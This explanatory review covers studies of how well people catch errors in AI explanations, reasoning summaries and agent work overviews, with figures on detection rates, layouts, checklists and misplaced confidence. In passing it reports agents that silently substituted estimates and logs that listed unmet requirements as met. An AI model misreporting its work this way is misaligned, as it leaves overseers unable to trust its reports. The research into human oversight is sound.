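Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in AI explanations to find out which ones readers notice. Each of 800 participants read one explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the judgment and their trust in the system on seven-point scales. The last column counts people who missed the error and gave at least one rating of 5 or more.

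| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Readers who missed the error and still relied on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | |
| Step omitted | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 13.0% |

Readers were about twice as likely to miss an omission and still rely on the AI as they were to do so with the other errors, because they missed omissions more often. Among readers who missed an error, 45 percent relied on the AI after an omission, 47 percent after a contradiction and 39 percent after an invention.

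Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the omitted steps may have been too obvious to need stating, so some misses may not have been failures of judgment. But these readers could look at the picture and scenario themselves. The shop owner who reads that the second loan is cheaper, fees included, is less likely to notice that the fee was a guess.

Participants also reported errors more often when the wording was cautious, in 50.4 percent of explanations with words such as "might" compared with 40.5 percent of those with words such as "definitely". Their agreement and trust hardly changed. A summarizer that cuts "probably" to save space could therefore make readers less alert to errors, even if it keeps every step of the argument.

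Six AI models had the same weakness when they checked the explanations, catching 30 to 68 percent of omissions but 70 to 94 percent of contradictions. Describing the types of error in the prompt raised detection of omissions from 31 to 79 percent without adding false alarms. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised it to 90 percent, but the checker then also flagged half of the sound explanations.

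### Why the full text helps less than expected

Readers who have the full reasoning text often struggle to use it. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people diagnosing errors complained that the reasoning was too long and had no summary, and some used web searches or their own knowledge instead.

Readers may also misjudge which parts of a text mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked 80 people with university degrees to read models' reasoning about simple arithmetic problems. For each of 50 marked sentences, participants chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. The researchers knew the answer because they had deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model continue from the altered text. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing.

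In one example, a model wrote that each sprint in a running problem was 60 meters long. The sentence whose removal changed the model's next step was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence that gives the distance is an obvious guess.

A summarizer would almost certainly drop that sentence, and usually it should. Deleting it changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily the final answer. The result matters more to someone reading the text to learn why a model behaved as it did. Even with the complete source, such a reader can misunderstand how the model used it.

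### Changing the layout

Condensing is only one way to make reasoning easier to read. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, kept the steps and changed how they appeared on screen. Their 125 participants checked solutions to school mathematics problems, most of which contained a planted error:

| Layout | Errors detected | Time per question |
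|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text shown step by step, with colored highlights | 80.6% | about 60 seconds |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | about 60 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 57.9 seconds |

Even with plain text, readers caught far more errors than in the exam study, probably because they could do the arithmetic themselves. A summary that removes the intermediate steps takes away this advantage.

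But more structure doesn't always help. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six reasoning formats with 50 participants. People preferred reasoning that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step text. With the preferred formats, they also more often marked correct reasoning as wrong, and they combined high trust with little willingness to check. A difference in method may explain the apparent conflict between the two studies. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same steps, whereas Lim and colleagues had the model reason differently for each format, so their participants read different texts.

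A third test used summaries with the source still available. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide reasoning texts into phases and summarize each one, and readers could click through to the original words. With the summaries, the 18 participants described the reasoning strategy better than with the raw text and found the work easier. But they judged whether the answer was correct about as often in all three layouts, with 17, 16 and 17 right out of 18. The problems were so easy that the summaries had little room to improve on the raw text.

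### Checking an agent's finished work

Summaries of an agent's work are harder to judge, because the agent may have made dozens of small decisions that nobody asked about. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports a first study in which 12 employees of a large technology company used a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent compared the cost of annual passes and day tickets for a family's visits to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate, much like the guessed loan fee. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

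The researchers then made three kinds of overview by hand and asked 12 employees, eight of them from the first study, to judge finished tasks:

| Overview | Correct judgments when the agent had failed |
|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% (9 of 23) |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% (12 of 23) |
| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% (15 of 23) |

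The order makes sense, because an estimated ticket price would appear in a list of assumptions. But each overview came with its own tasks, only two of which were failures, so the checklist may have had easier tasks. People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

All three overviews followed the agent's log, even where the log was wrong. If the log listed a requirement as met, the checklist showed it as met.

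In a final study, 12 other employees used both the plain log and a new display that linked a checklist to the log. They judged 35 of 48 results correctly with the log and 37 of 48 with the new display. When they wrongly accepted a failed result, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the log and 4.8 with the new display. The researchers suspect that a column of green check marks contributed to the higher confidence.

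Programmers can be just as confident after a much shorter report. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with Python skills a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They warned participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. In some tasks, the code passed these checks despite a defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

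These participants could see all the code. The message that the checks had passed was true, but it did not cover the requirement that the code violated. Skill and time spent were both associated with better results. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, though the groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

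Links to evidence may not be enough to make readers rely less on an AI's answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that connects each claim in an AI's answer to passages in research papers. Readers who used it trusted the answers less but relied on them just as much. The researchers think that checking took too much effort for the benefit it offered, partly because the interface was hard to use.

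### Short tasks and a single layer

Most of these studies used short tasks and people with no special expertise in the subject. The technology employees and programmers are exceptions, but they missed many errors too. Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly complain that controlled research on oversight in general relies mostly on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

The AI also failed much more often in the exam study than a current model would on most everyday questions. If it were right 95 percent of the time, a person who accepted every answer would be too. Someone who accepted and rejected answers at the summary group's rates would be right only 64 percent of the time, mostly because they would reject correct answers. Real users would presumably learn to accept more answers and then catch fewer of the remaining errors. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described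 becoming "mindless" once the AI was doing a good job.

Readers with more expertise, higher stakes and more time could be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than participants in the exam study were. A hospital director knows her own wards and can phone the pharmacy to check, while the participants had to decide from what was on the screen.

None of the studies tested summaries of summaries. When people read a condensed text, a model or a researcher had written it directly from the source. The exam study's design could be extended to longer chains by having separate groups read the first, second and third layer of the same text and judge the same answers. With 400 judgments of wrong answers per group instead of 100, the standard error of the difference in detection rates between two groups would fall from about 7 percentage points to 3.5, which is small enough to show whether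 a third layer lowers detection by ten points.
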